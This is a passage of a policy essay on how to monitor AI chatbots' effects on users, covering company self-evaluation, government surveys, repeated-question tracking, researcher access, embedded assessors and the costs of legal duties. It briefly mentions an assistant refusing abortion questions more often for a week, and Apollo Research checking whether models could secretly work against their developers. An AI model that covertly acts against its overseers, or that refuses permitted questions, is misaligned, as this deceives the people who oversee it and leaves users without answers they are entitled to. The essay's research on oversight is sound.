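In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026), Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, warns about companies evaluating their own AI. Under the EU's AI Act and California's main AI safety law, SB 53, a company largely runs its own evaluation, chooses the method and defines the harmful behaviour, and it doesn't need a third party to confirm the results. With outcome monitoring, it could also choose the survey question and date most likely to produce favourable results.

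Belli contrasts this with European food law, which defines what "safe" means and has national authorities take samples and audit businesses. A laboratory can test food for bacteria without relying on anyone's opinion, but people disagree about which changes of belief are harmful. The comparison still supports dividing the work between the company and an outside body, which could choose the questions and the dates, publish them before the test starts, and receive the answers directly. The company would only assign the versions.

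#### The incentive not to look

A company that studies its users and finds harm creates evidence that people can use against it in court, a risk it could avoid by not doing the study. In November 2025, court filings by American school districts alleged that Meta had dropped a 2020 study after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had stopped because the study's method was flawed. Whichever account is right, other companies' lawyers will have noticed that the study became evidence.

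A law that only required companies to publish what they already measure would make this worse, because their safest response would be to measure less.

Lange discusses a subtler way to avoid knowing about harm, in which a developer could build its system so that nobody can detect harmful patterns and say it did so to protect privacy. Lange accepts this if privacy is the real reason but condemns it if the aim is ignorance, and wants companies to document their decisions so that others can review their reasons. The distinction would be hard to enforce, because a company that deletes chats after 30 days may sincerely want to protect users and also be glad that the evidence is gone.

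A simpler approach would be to require a minimum amount of measurement, so that companies can't choose ignorance. Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk. US law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though the facts its investigators gather remain available. Similar protection for the required trials would encourage honest work, but it would also deprive injured people of evidence. Secrecy would be worse. Stein and colleagues note that when governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have conflicted with public safety. A reasonable compromise would be to publish every result and stop courts from treating a bad result as proof of negligence, while letting people sue a company that learned of a harm and did nothing.

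### Alternatives to a duty on developers

#### Government-run monitoring

Stein and colleagues want governments to lead the monitoring by combining information about which products use a model, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. A government could ask companies how many users they have, broken down by industry, region or purpose. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics can already compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues also mention an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm.

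Their plan includes surveys of affected people, so it would measure some outcomes. A statistics office can also reach people who have given up assistants or never used one, which a developer can't easily do. But combining these sources is less likely to reveal causes than the paper suggests. Confounding would remain a problem unless the government also had an experiment or a staggered launch to study.

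#### Tracking answers over time

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes asking assistants the same questions every day or week and keeping the answers. Metaxa and Engler's own system, AI Watchman, covers hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated restrictions on abortion medication, it recorded GPT-5 refusing to answer questions about abortion more often. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know why the rate changed.

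Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each question 15 to 25 times because answers vary by chance. Asking five assistants one question on each of 300 topics, 20 times a week, would take about 1.6 million prompts a year in a single language. They also want laws that protect researchers from being sued for this work, and they expect companies to be reluctant to share data.

This is output testing, which doesn't measure anyone's beliefs, but it would make outcome research easier. If a survey found that opinions about abortion had changed one autumn, researchers could use the record to check whether the assistant's answers had changed too. Without the record, they couldn't reconstruct those answers afterwards. It would be less useful for assistants that remember their users, because a test account doesn't receive the same answers as a real person.

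#### Guaranteed access for researchers

Belli argues that access should be a legal right because social media companies withdrew it when it was voluntary. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertisements. Twitter ended academics' free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024.

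Chatbots are even harder to study from outside, since only the user and the company can see a conversation. Without the company's help, researchers have to ask people to donate their chats. Even with guaranteed access, researchers can monitor outcomes only if the developer already surveys its users, or if they can recruit users themselves and learn which version of the chatbot each person had.

#### Assessors inside the companies

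Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside assessors work inside their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, the research nonprofit that ran the programming experiments, would have access similar to employees'. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff took part and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

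Anthropic can remove confidential details from outside assessments. The first of these, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had done this.

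OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. OpenAI says the first assessments concern how models behave during training and when its staff use them (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo, for instance, will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers.

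*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests of its models. The review's subject sounds closest to outcome monitoring because it includes manipulation, but the review does not study users. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and can ask for redactions.

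The assessors' narrow scope is deliberate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends starting with the monitoring and security of AI agents inside companies and with whether models behave as intended. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes slightly further by asking assessors to examine significant incidents of real-world harm.

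Assessors could learn much more about outcomes if companies gave them access like an employee's. They could find out which experiments a company has run on its users, whether it measured anything besides satisfaction and time spent, and whether it shelved a worrying result. This access would directly counter a company's incentive to avoid looking for harmful effects.

| Approach | What it observes | Does it measure outcomes? |
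|---|---|---|
| Government-run monitoring | Numbers of users, types of use, incidents, surveys and economic statistics | Partly, but it rarely shows causes |
| Tracking answers over time | Assistants' replies to fixed questions | No |
| Guaranteed researcher access | Data the company already holds | Only if the company collected it, or researchers survey users themselves |
| Embedded assessors | Models, training, internal tests and safeguards | Not under the current terms |

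### What a duty could require

The table compares possible duties, from least to most demanding. The costs are rough illustrations. They cover payments to participants and interviewers but not staff, and are based on $10 per completed survey, $300 per clinical interview and $100 a year per panel member.

| Duty | Possible cost | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Publish existing measurements | Almost nothing | What companies already know |
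| Survey volunteers before releasing a major update | $22,000 to detect a three-point difference; $780,000 for half a point | Average effects of the update on the beliefs or feelings in the survey |
| Investigate severe cases when a regulator orders it | About $160,000 for each comparison | Whether a feature makes a rare harm more common |
| Fund an independent opt-in panel | $1 million a year for 10,000 people | Changes over months or years, across several assistants |

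A sensible first step would be to require companies by law to publish in full their estimates of how common worrying conversations are and the results of their experiments on users, including the method and the number of people involved. The law should also require at least one test, so that companies can't comply by measuring nothing.

The best candidate for a legal duty is surveying volunteers before a major update. A large company could easily afford it. An outside body would choose a few questions, for example about false medical beliefs, confidence in one's own judgment and satisfaction with other people. Lawmakers would have to define a major update, perhaps as any new default model or any change to memory, because companies would otherwise divide large changes into small ones to avoid the survey. The survey would cover only the first few weeks of use and would miss rare harm.

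For rare harm, a regulator could order a study like the one described earlier, with 23,500 people in each group. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of unharmed users, clinicians would have to interview about 540 people to find the 70 or so real cases, assuming the software missed nobody and everyone agreed to talk. Checking for missed cases would cost far more, because they would be scattered among the more than 46,000 people not flagged. Such a study is too expensive and intrusive to do routinely, but it is reasonable when complaints or incident reports point to a particular feature.

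An independent panel of users would add the most to current knowledge. A university or statistics office could recruit 10,000 people who use various assistants, survey them several times a year, and invite them to share their chats. A levy on large developers could fund the panel, so that no company could cut the funding after a bad result. The panel could follow people who switched assistants or stopped using them, and it could include customers of small companies that can't run their own studies.

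The law would also have to require developers to assign panel members to different versions at random, so that the panel could show whether a version caused a change. If all 10,000 members used the same assistant and answered a survey beforehand, the panel could detect a difference of about 0.8 points between two versions. The estimates for each assistant would be less precise if members were spread over several. Only about ten members would have a problem that affects one user in 1,000, and people in crisis might be the least likely to join.
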